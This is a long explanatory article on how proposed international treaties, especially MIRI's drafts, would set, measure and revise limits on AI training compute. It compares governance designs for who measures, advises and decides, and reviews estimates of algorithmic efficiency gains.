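# Scientific advice on AI compute limits in international treaties

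## What would scientists be asked to judge about AI compute limits?

An AI compute limit is a legal cap on the amount of calculation that anyone may use to train an AI model. Several groups of researchers have drafted international treaties around such a cap, mostly because they fear that AI systems far more capable than people could escape human control. No such treaty is in force. The amount of calculation needed to train a dangerous model changes as the technology improves, so some drafts let an agency change the cap later. The agency would need someone to tell it what a given amount of calculation can now produce.

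The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has worked out the idea of treaty limits on AI compute in the most detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid large training runs everywhere. A companion text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, puts the same limits in treaty language and appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters describe themselves as "not policymakers" and offer it as an illustration.

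### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means feeding the model text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and adjusting the parameters so that its predictions improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, measured in FLOP per second, is a separate quantity.

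Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is there because passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^12), or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, just above the level at which MIRI's drafts would ban training.

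The drafts measure hardware against one Nvidia chip, the H100, which performs about 10^15 operations a second. They would let people keep up to 16 of these, worth around $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Running at half their rated speed, a realistic rate, 16 H100s would need about four years to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP. They would reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the drafts start to require reports, in about two weeks. Monitoring chips therefore protects well against a secret run near the ban but rather little against a small unreported one.

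Pistillo and colleagues point out that there is no agreed standard for counting compute. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns general patterns from a mass of data. The European Union's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The *Tentative Draft* covers any process that optimises a model's parameters, and it includes a rule to stop developers from lowering the total by choosing a different number format. Two laws with the same compute figure may therefore limit somewhat different things.

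### Why drafters choose compute, and what it misses

The main attraction of limiting compute is that developers must plan and pay for it before training a model and inspectors can check it afterwards, whereas regulators can't see what a model can do until it exists. Training a leading model also costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold leaves universities and small firms alone. Scher and colleagues add the argument that matters most for a treaty between rivals. Leading AI development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, so outsiders have some hope of finding the chips and monitoring their use.

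Limits on compute also have a scientific basis. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as its training compute rises, along curves known as scaling laws. The practical advantages of using compute would matter little if it were unrelated to a model's ability.

Compute is only a proxy for danger, which nobody can measure directly, and lower prediction error doesn't by itself make a model dangerous. What a model can do in practice rises with compute much less smoothly than its error falls. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-3. During its development, early models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and would vanish under a finer measure. Pistillo and colleagues reply that we often care about all-or-nothing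 outcomes, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. Scientists advising on a limit can test small models and extrapolate if a smooth measure of a dangerous skill exists. Otherwise, they may not learn where the jump occurs until a model has passed it.

Training compute also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Methods applied after pre-training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, can improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and a few match an increase of more than twentyfold. A twentyfold gain would make a model trained with just under 10^24 FLOP perform roughly like one trained with 2 × 10^25. MIRI's drafts partly address this with a separate, lower cap on post-training. But their definition of training excludes prompting, because it changes no parameters, and also excludes letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. Better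 algorithms also keep lowering the compute needed for any given ability.

Small models can also have narrow, dangerous skills. When researchers set MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules, to seek toxic ones, it produced tens of thousands of candidate poisons in under six hours. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took very little compute compared with language models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI accounted for this by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, compared with 10^26 for models in general.

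Pistillo and colleagues conclude that a threshold should serve as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and not as an end in itself. That is a sensible defence of compute thresholds in domestic law, but it applies less well to a treaty ban. When a filter catches a harmless model, the developer only has to do some extra paperwork. A ban set too low forbids harmless and perhaps valuable models, and one set too high permits what the treaty exists to stop. Compute is probably still the best basis for a treaty limit, since nobody can inspect the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. But the threshold for a ban has to be much more accurate than the threshold for a filter, which makes advising on it more demanding.

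### The figures in law and in the drafts

| Instrument | Status | Training compute | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of "systemic risk": the provider must test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure |
| California SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework from the largest developers |
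| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 10^26 operations | Published safety framework and incident reports from large developers |
| MIRI's drafts | Proposed | 10^22 FLOP | Advance report to an international agency, which may monitor the run |
| MIRI's drafts | Proposed | 10^23 FLOP of post-training | Ban |
| MIRI's drafts | Proposed | 10^24 FLOP | Ban |

The three laws impose duties on developers but do not ban anyone from training a model, whatever its size. Only the proposals contain bans, and their figures are the lowest in the table. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gave the same three figures in May 2026, six months after the main paper.

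Other drafters have proposed very different limits from MIRI's. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four give no figure because they deal mainly with verification methods. The other four would ban training above 10^24, 10^25, 10^27 and 10^27 FLOP, so the strictest and loosest differ by a factor of a thousand. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists older proposals, with suggested thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The lowest comes from *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), an early draft with separate thresholds for a moratorium and for regulation.

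The drafters did not derive their numbers from a body of evidence, which helps explain the thousandfold spread. "Nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels," write Scher and colleagues at MIRI. The *Tentative Draft* describes many of its quantities as best guesses that need further study. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would hold new training below the scale of two models that anyone could download in 2025. By the estimates that Scher and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The rationale for the lower limit is that better methods will eventually make even smaller training runs produce more capable models.

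### Measuring, advising and deciding

MIRI's reasoning for its figure combines three tasks that a working agency would do well to separate. The first is a finding about the evidence, that nobody knows where the danger begins. The second is a judgement about risk, that a cap set too high would do far more harm than one set too low. The third is the decision to write 10^24 into the text. It does no harm for a few researchers to do all three in a paper, but it might do harm if the same people did all three in an agency with power over every large computing site on earth.

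Measuring means finding out what a given amount of compute makes possible. This includes estimating what a competent team could produce today with 10^24 FLOP and the best known methods, how much more it could do with three times as much compute, and how sure anyone can be of the answers. The estimates may be very uncertain, but they do not depend on what anyone wants the limit to be.

Advising means saying where the limit should lie in view of those answers. Suppose the scientists who do the measuring report a one-in-five chance that a run just under the cap would yield a model able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Whether that chance is too high depends on how bad the outcome would be, what medicine and industry would lose under a tighter cap, and how wide a margin the treaty's members want, so further experiments can't settle it. Scientists can explain what each option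 would probably lead to, and they may well recommend one. The people who receive their advice should be able to tell which parts are findings and which are recommendations.

The decision belongs to whoever has the legal power to make it and answers to governments for using that power. In the *Tentative Draft*, the agency's director-general decides at first and may change a threshold immediately in an emergency. After thirty days, the decision passes to a council of member states.

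This work is separate from verification, which checks whether states have kept to the limit. Verification teams would count chips, read power meters, rerun declared computations and inspect suspect buildings to find out, for example, whether a country trained a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP when it was allowed 10^24. The measurement team would assess what a model trained with that much compute can do. A treaty can fail because states break the limit or because the limit stops being useful. Inspectors could find every state in compliance with a cap that better algorithms had made ineffective two years earlier.

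The two kinds of work would share some material, though. Under the *Tentative Draft*, a state must declare any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before it starts, hand over the training code, and supply saved copies of the model on request. These powers are meant for overseeing individual runs, but they would also give a measurement team a steady supply of models of known size, built with methods the team could read. No outside scientist has that now.

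### Where the talks stand

No government has proposed a compute cap, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. But the United States and China have begun to talk more about AI. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they set up a regular exchange that the Americans call the Super Intelligence Dialogue ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was to meet by November. The White House, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), said its purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The two governments also agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), on faster work on military crisis communications.

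The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. President Trump told NBC afterwards that both men favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what minimum meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more definite understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen noted nine days later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). None of these announcements mentions a limit on training compute.

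Other signs suggest that a treaty agency is less likely. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Washington would press G20 countries not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Trump has also said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy while it tries to build its own supply, and that it was probably many years behind. If China catches up, the chip supply chain will be less concentrated, and MIRI's plan for tracking chips depends on that concentration. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December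 at the G20 summit in Miami.

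## How do draft treaties divide the work between scientists and officials?

Drafters of AI treaties have written much more about who may change a compute limit than about who would advise changing it. The two most detailed drafts, both from MIRI, are the *Tentative Draft* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the agreement by Scher and colleagues. In both, staff of a new agency test AI models and report to the agency's director-general, who can change the limit immediately for thirty days. Member states then decide whether to keep the change.

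Three other designs differ more in who decides. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* has a yearly conference of states set the limit. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, from *International Agreements on AI Safety*, has government testing institutes set it. Forethought, a research group, has sketched a plan in which a panel of experts makes the decisive judgment. None of the five has a scientific panel that advises on the limit and is independent of whoever sets it.

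| Design | Who measures | Who advises | Who decides | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tentative Draft* | Agency staff | The director-general | The director-general for thirty days, then a majority of a 15-member council | At once in an emergency |
| Scher and colleagues | Staff of a technical body | The director-general | The director-general for thirty days, then the US and China, each with a veto | At once in an emergency |
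| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | Nobody named | Nobody named | A conference of member states; later, an agency | At least once a year |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | AI safety institutes | The same institutes | The same institutes; states enforce | No timetable |
| Forethought | Nobody named | Nobody named | A panel of leading experts | No timetable; a one-month pause follows |

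### One agency to test and propose

The *Tentative Draft* would create an International Superintelligence Agency. All member states would meet once a year in its conference. Between meetings, an executive council would supervise the agency. The council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten other states elected for two years. The permanent staff would work in a technical secretariat under the director-general.

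*Article XIII* covers the measuring. The agency may require tests of any model that a developer has declared and trained within the limits. Its officials run the tests with methods it chooses, at its own facilities or at monitored computing sites. The tests are meant to show whether the compute thresholds, the limits on unmonitored chips or the boundaries of banned research need revising. Technical Reviews, one of the secretariat's seven initial divisions, would presumably do this work, though the drafters don't say so.

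Under the single clause on advice, the secretariat proposes changes "by means of the Director-General", so the testers' findings reach the council through their boss. The director-general does not have to pass on the testers' own report, or tell the council how uncertain the testers were or whether they disagreed.

Under the draft treaty, an ordinary change to a threshold needs a majority of the council. If waiting would pose a security risk, the director-general may make the change first and seek approval afterwards. Amending the treaty's main text requires the agreement of every member state. The figure of 10^24 FLOP is in that main text, but the drafters class it as a technical detail, so the council can change it by majority. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly separates amendments from technical changes.

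### From a worrying test to a council vote

Suppose the treaty has been in force for two years and the ban still stands at 10^24 FLOP. A company in one member state wants to train a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Under Article IV, its government reports the run in advance. The run may go ahead if the agency hasn't answered after thirty days, but the agency can extend this deadline as often as it likes. The company trains the model, and the agency asks for a copy.

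The agency's testers find that the model can break into well-defended computer networks on its own. Until now, only models trained with about ten times as much compute could do that. The testers tell the director-general, who must judge whether waiting for the council would be a security risk. She doesn't need anyone else's agreement, and she lowers the ban's threshold to 3 × 10^23 the same afternoon.

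In another country, a second company is halfway through a run of 5 × 10^23 that the agency approved a month earlier. Governments must halt any run they discover above the threshold, and it may resume only with the agency's approval. The drafters don't say whether this covers runs approved under the old limit, but an emergency change would achieve little if it exempted them.

The director-general probably also has to lower the number of chips that anyone may keep outside monitored sites. Scher and colleagues estimate that the 16 H100 chips now permitted would need two years to reach the old ban's compute threshold if they used a fast, low-precision number format. At that rate, they could reach the new threshold in about seven months. She can cut the permitted number under the same emergency power, but some people who owned their chips legally will then be in breach the same day.

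The change now goes to the council under the rules in *Article III*. The director-general tries to bring all fifteen members to agreement. If they can't agree within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, and if all ten vote, six can make the new limit permanent for every country in the treaty. Nobody has a veto, so the United States and China could both vote against the change and lose. If the vote fails, or if the council hasn't approved the change by the thirtieth day, the ban goes back to 10^24.

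The members may have little information when they vote. The agency may tell member states which tests it ran and summarize the results, but it doesn't have to do either. Member states can't examine the model unless its owner lets them. Only the director-general can release the details, and only if she thinks this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. The council supervises the secretariat and could press her for more information. Under the draft as written, though, six governments could decide the limit based on a summary from the office that had already changed it.

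The drafters say that an emergency change lapses without the council's approval, but not when the council must take it up or whether a director-general who loses the vote may announce the same change again the next day. They also don't limit the emergency power to lowering a threshold, though it's hard to see how a delay in raising one could be a security risk.

A more serious gap is the agency's power to pause a training run "or class of training runs" if monitoring turns up worrying abilities or behaviour. The pause needs no vote and lasts, with no time limit, until the agency considers the runs safe. A director-general who expected to lose a council vote could pause every run above 3 × 10^23, which would have much the same effect as lowering the ban threshold. The council's remedy would be to recall her, which takes a two-thirds majority.

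Exempting one kind of AI from the ban, such as a medical model, takes a two-thirds vote of the council, while changing the ban for everyone takes only a simple majority. A government that wanted looser rules for medical AI would therefore need fewer votes to raise the limit for all AI than to obtain an exemption.

### Two governments with a veto

Scher and colleagues keep most of this system but replace the council with one that starts with two members, the United States and China, and can add others later. The director-general of its technical body has the same thirty-day power. After that, the change needs the approval of both governments, as the lower ban would in the imagined case. No other country would have a vote, and the two governments could also amend the agreement without the rest.

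In the *Tentative Draft*, the American and Chinese governments would know much more than the council members. The technical body must give both governments everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, to support their own compliance checks. American and Chinese inspectors must also approve every run above 10^22 FLOP in writing, on site, before it starts. Each government could therefore have its own scientists review the agency's test results, but they still could not examine the model itself without the owner's consent. This is the closest either MIRI draft comes to providing a second opinion. Other member states would get a summary at most.

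The agreement would also make measuring easier, because runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only approved training methods. If developers can't adopt new methods, a given amount of compute should produce roughly the same abilities from year to year, and the testers would mostly be looking for signs that the restrictions were failing. Scher and colleagues don't expect the restrictions to hold perfectly. They also want the technical body to watch for better ways of drawing out an old model's abilities, such as new prompting methods.

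Scher and colleagues give two reasons for a small council. The agreement can adapt faster when fewer governments must agree to a change. And because both governments on the council must agree, neither can relax the thresholds on its own under short-term pressure.

The second reason holds up well against deliberate loosening, but a threshold can also loosen without being changed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling threefold a year. At that rate, a ban left at 10^24 FLOP for two years would permit abilities that had needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. A government that wanted a looser limit could therefore get one by vetoing every change and waiting. The restrictions on research would slow this drift, perhaps by a lot, but the veto would still favour governments that preferred to leave the threshold where it was.

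The *Tentative Draft* has a milder version of the same problem, since the old limit returns when the council can't agree. A treaty could instead lower the limit on a fixed schedule unless the council voted to keep it unchanged, but neither draft does this.

### Conferences, institutes and a panel

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* has the simplest procedure. The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, and developers must meet safety rules from 10^21. Member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban. The articles on these meetings contain no voting rule and assign no one to prepare the evidence, so delegates would presumably bring whatever their own governments had found. At the threefold rate of progress, the ban would allow about three times as much by the end of each year as at the beginning.

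The member states also promise to negotiate a permanent agency. Until then, governments would decide without a scientific staff. The agency would take over both thresholds and research how to control very powerful AI. It could lift the ban if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build superhuman AI safely. The agency would measure, advise and decide, and the draft includes no council to check it, so it would judge its own research when deciding whether to lift the ban. The negotiators might well add a council.

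The Conditional AI Safety Treaty leaves more decisions to experts. It relies on AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, which several countries have set up since 2023. The institutes would choose the threshold, decide how to count compute and revise both as needed. They would also test models above the threshold during training. If they judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, states would have to make sure that its development stopped.

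This draft's threshold triggers tests and audits rather than a ban, so a mistake in the number would do less harm than in MIRI's drafts. It is harder to decide, later in the process, which risks are unacceptable. Testers can estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but how much of that risk a society should accept isn't a technical question. The institutes belong to national governments, and the drafters think the treaty needs both the United States and China. They offer no rule for a case in which an American institute and its Chinese counterpart disagree about a model.

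Domestic rules have usually given the job of revising compute thresholds to a single office. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that President Biden's executive order left revisions to the commerce secretary, and that a vetoed California bill, SB 1047, would have left them to a state agency. Heim and Koessler, whom it cites, would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. It also describes a proposal by Cass-Beggs and others that sets no numerical limit and forbids development above an "unacceptable risk" until adequate safeguards exist. Such a rule requires expert judgement every time it is applied, whereas a compute limit requires it only when the limit is set or revised.

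Forethought's sketch, which isn't a treaty text, is the only one of these designs with a separate panel of experts. Its author calls it work in progress and doesn't plan to take it further. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month once the panel decided that an "intelligence explosion" had begun, meaning a speed-up in technology comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The panel would use AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic statistics as guidelines. During the pause, the United States would host a convention to draft treaties, open to other countries that had also paused.

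This plan is attractive because politicians settle the consequences beforehand, so the experts don't have to weigh the downsides of a pause. In practice, the experts could hardly ignore those downsides, because they would all know that a yes would halt the American AI industry for a month, and companies and governments would lobby them accordingly. The panel's answer would be the decision rather than advice, and the sketch doesn't cover who would appoint the panel.

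### The case for keeping the testers in-house

In both MIRI drafts, the people who do the measuring work for the director-general, who receives their findings and can create or disband technical divisions, including the one that tests models. In the *Tentative Draft*, every member state sends a representative to the division that decides which research is banned, but states have no such right in the testing division.

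A director-general could lean toward leniency or strictness. The council that appoints her can reappoint her once, after four years, so in her first term she has a reason not to annoy governments that want to train larger models. But an agency founded to prevent superintelligence may be quick to see danger. Scher and colleagues worry about "overzealous actors" who might impose restrictions with little benefit, and rely on the council to stop them.

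The council can overrule the director-general only when there is a change to vote on. If she acts on a bad test, the member states can reverse the change within a month. If she dismisses a warning from the testers, there is no vote, and under the *Tentative Draft* the council may never learn of the test. The American and Chinese governments would be more likely to learn of it under the other draft, because they receive all the technical body's information. The treaty's drafters fear a limit set too high far more than one set too low, so a dismissed warning is the more dangerous failure, and the *Tentative Draft* guards against it least.

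Scher and colleagues favor this structure partly because it lets the technical body make decisions rapidly. A council could easily keep up with steady progress, since at a threefold efficiency gain per year, a fixed ban loosens by roughly a tenth in a month. A sudden advance might require faster decisions. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given ability about sevenfold. After another discovery like that, a training run just under 10^24 FLOP could produce what had taken 7 × 10^24 before, and any developer who knew would want to start immediately.

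That is a good argument for letting one official act before a review, but it doesn't explain why there should be no outside review at all. Independent scientists could repeat the tests during the thirty days and report to the council before it voted, while the emergency limit stayed in force.

The other reason is secrecy. The testers would see companies' code and training data, and other people might learn from their results which methods work or how to misuse a model. MIRI describes the details of the tests as secret by default. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has a similar duty of confidentiality and still publishes regular, detailed reports. This shows that a secretive agency can publish, but under the MIRI drafts, whether it did would depend on the director-general.

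Secrecy rules out a fully public review, at least of the most sensitive tests, but a small group of outside scientists bound to confidentiality could still review them. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, two rival governments would already receive the technical body's information, so sharing it with a few vetted scientists would add little risk.

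## How can a team estimate what a given amount of compute can produce?

Scientists who test AI models, whether inside or outside a treaty agency, would need to estimate how much training compute it takes to produce a model with a particular dangerous ability, how fast that amount is falling, and how far off their estimates might be. Nobody has done this for a treaty, but researchers who study AI progress have worked out most parts of the calculation.

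### From test scores to a compute figure

The team starts by defining the ability that the limit should prevent in terms it can test, such as "breaks into half of a set of well-defended test networks without human help" rather than "good at hacking".

Next, the team needs scores from models whose training compute it knows. The best evidence comes from a series of models that differ in size but share the same algorithms and data. In public results, larger training runs usually also use better algorithms and data, so it's hard to tell which raised the scores. An agency could train the series itself. Models at 10^22, 3 × 10^22, 10^23 and 3 × 10^23 FLOP would take 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP in all, or about two weeks on a thousand H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed.

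For models that other people trained, the team should check the compute figures. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends counting compute in two ways. One uses the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The other multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed, the training time and the share of that speed the chips achieved, usually between 20% and 60%. The two counts differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is small compared with the other errors in this calculation.

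The team can now fit a curve to the scores. Suppose that the 10^22 model breaks into 5% of the test networks, and that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success by four. A 10^23 model would then succeed about 17% of the time and a 10^24 model about 46%. The success rate would reach 50% at roughly 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. But if a threefold or a sixfold increase in the odds fits the scores just as well, that point could lie anywhere from 4 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^24. The ban in MIRI's drafts, at 10^24, falls inside that range, so the team could not say whether the ban would prevent models from reaching a 50% success rate. Officials who saw only the central estimate would think that it narrowly did.

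Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the same kind of S-shaped curve to measure ability in general. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI. Their formula is:

score = σ(slope × (ability of the model − difficulty of the benchmark))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0% to 100%, and a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting all the scores at once puts every model and benchmark on one scale. Any single test soon stops being useful for comparing models, because old models score zero on hard tests and new models score close to 100% on easy ones. With a shared scale, overlapping tests can link models released years apart.

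The research group Epoch AI maintains a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On the original scale, Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. In late 2025 the ten strongest models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or four to five months of progress at that rate.

A treaty team could use such an index to track frontier models, but the team would still need to test for the particular skill it is concerned about. Erben and colleagues note that compute predicts average performance over many tasks much better than performance on any one of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their general ability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. A smooth curve can also miss a sudden jump in ability, such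 as GPT-3's in arithmetic.

Finally, the team corrects its figure for progress in methods since it ran the tests, and subtracts a safety margin. The size of the margin is a value judgement, but the team can calculate how long a given margin will last.

### How quickly the answer expires

If the compute that a given ability requires falls by the same factor every year, then:

C(t) = C0 / g^t

The compute needed t years from now is C0 / g^t, where C0 is the compute needed today and g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. With g = 3, the 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in the hacking example falls to about 4 × 10^23 after one year and 1.4 × 10^23 after two. A ban left at 10^24 FLOP would by then allow what takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today.

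This makes the timing of reviews very important. With g = 3, a fixed cap loosens threefold between yearly reviews. If reviews are six years apart, roughly the interval between the UN climate panel's main assessments, it loosens by a factor of 3^6, or 729. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would by then permit what takes about 7 × 10^26 FLOP today, seven times the threshold in California's law.

The table shows how much a fixed cap loosens for different values of g. The last column shows how long the margin lasts if members set the cap at a tenth of the dangerous level.

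| Yearly gain (g) | After six months | After one year | After two years | After six years | Tenfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times | 64 times | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 1.7 times | 3 times | 9 times | 729 times | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 2.4 times | 6 times | 36 times | 47,000 times | 15 months |
| 10 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 100 times | 1 million times | 1 year |
| 60 | 7.7 times | 60 times | 3,600 times | 47 billion times | 7 months |

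The largest numbers show how an error in g compounds, but they aren't realistic forecasts, since no trend of that kind is likely to last six years. A team that thinks g is 3 when it is really 6 will be wrong by a factor of 2 after one year and 64 after six.

Frequent reviews also reduce reliance on old forecasts, because the team measures C0 afresh each time it tests new models. The value of g then matters only for the months until the next review, and the safety margin has to cover only those months plus the time officials take to act. The case for frequent reviews is stronger for a ban than for the EU's threshold, which Erben and colleagues recommend reviewing twice a year, with the option of an extra review after a breakthrough.

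### What researchers have measured

The threefold figure that MIRI's drafters use comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They compared how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text from Wikipedia and an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They fitted a scaling law with extra terms that let later models make better use of their parameters and data. After trying about 90 versions of the formula, they found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes g about 2.7, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

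This estimate is now mainly of historical interest. The data end in 2023, and the study leaves out everything developers do to a model after pre-training. The trend also implies a roughly 22,000-fold gain over nine years, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues warn that they never directly observed a gain that large.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* brought the method closer to the present. Its formula for progress is:

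ability = k × log(compute) + b

In this model, k measures how much ability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each family trained with a single recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a g of about 6.

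The uncertainty is very large, mostly because of k. The estimates of g are 4 and 5 from two of the Llama families and 20 from the third. With margins of error included, they range from 1, which means no progress, to 50. Uncertainty about k also affects other conclusions. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. With methods held fixed, closing that gap would take about 500 times as much compute if k is 0.168, but about 6,000 times as much if k is 0.12, the value from the third family.

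They also tracked the models with the best methods for their time, whether or not those models were the most capable. This gave a g of 9, with a range of 3 to 40. A treaty team should probably prefer this version, because a cap has to constrain the most efficient developer, who may not have the strongest model.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used experiments instead of historical records. They retrained small models with older components in place of modern ones and measured how much more compute these versions needed. At small scale, the combined gain from all the improvements they tested, plus others with published estimates, was less than 100 times, far short of 22,000.

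Some improvements may save more compute at larger scale, which would explain most of the gap. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than its predecessor to reach one level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. Extending such curves to the compute budgets of 2023 gave a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year. The switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and quantity of data accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters.

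| Study | Evidence | Yearly gain (g) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 231 models, 2012–2023, tested on predicting text | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments on small models, extended to 2023 compute | 2.1 | No single range; depends on the fitted curves |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most capable models | 38 benchmarks, with k from three Llama families | 6 | 1–50 |
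| Ho, Denain and colleagues, best methods | The same | 9 | 3–40 |

Surveys of this research published in 2026 have not narrowed the range of estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites 6. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists 3 for pre-training alone, and both 3.5 and 10 for the whole process of building a model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the published estimates at 3 to 60 times a year.

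The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Pre-training is only part of the work, and the methods developers apply afterwards have improved a great deal since 2023. A figure of 3 is therefore a reasonable minimum for planning but a poor central estimate. If I had to defend one number to a treaty's members, I would choose one closer to 6 and warn them that 10 is quite possible.

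### Gains that depend on scale

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, no single value of g applies to runs of every size. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports a similar pattern for pre-training, with gains of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the frontier.

This partly helps a treaty, because the small clusters that MIRI's drafts leave unmonitored would benefit less from new methods than the headline figures indicate. A cap might also slow progress, because researchers who can't train large models may never find the methods that work best on them. But a ban at 10^24 FLOP would still allow the big gains that Gundlach and colleagues describe, since that limit is almost eighty times the budget they use for 2023.

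Early warning is also harder because a new method that looks unremarkable at 10^22 FLOP could give a large advantage at 10^24. The team therefore has to include test models trained with compute up to the cap. It should also measure how each new method's advantage changes with scale, rather than rely on one multiplier from a small experiment.

Estimates of efficiency growth also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large models that all use the same modern design. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against the transformer's predecessor, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. Two honest teams could therefore report different figures to the same council. The team should compare new models with the best methods known at the last review, because the members set the current cap with those methods in mind.

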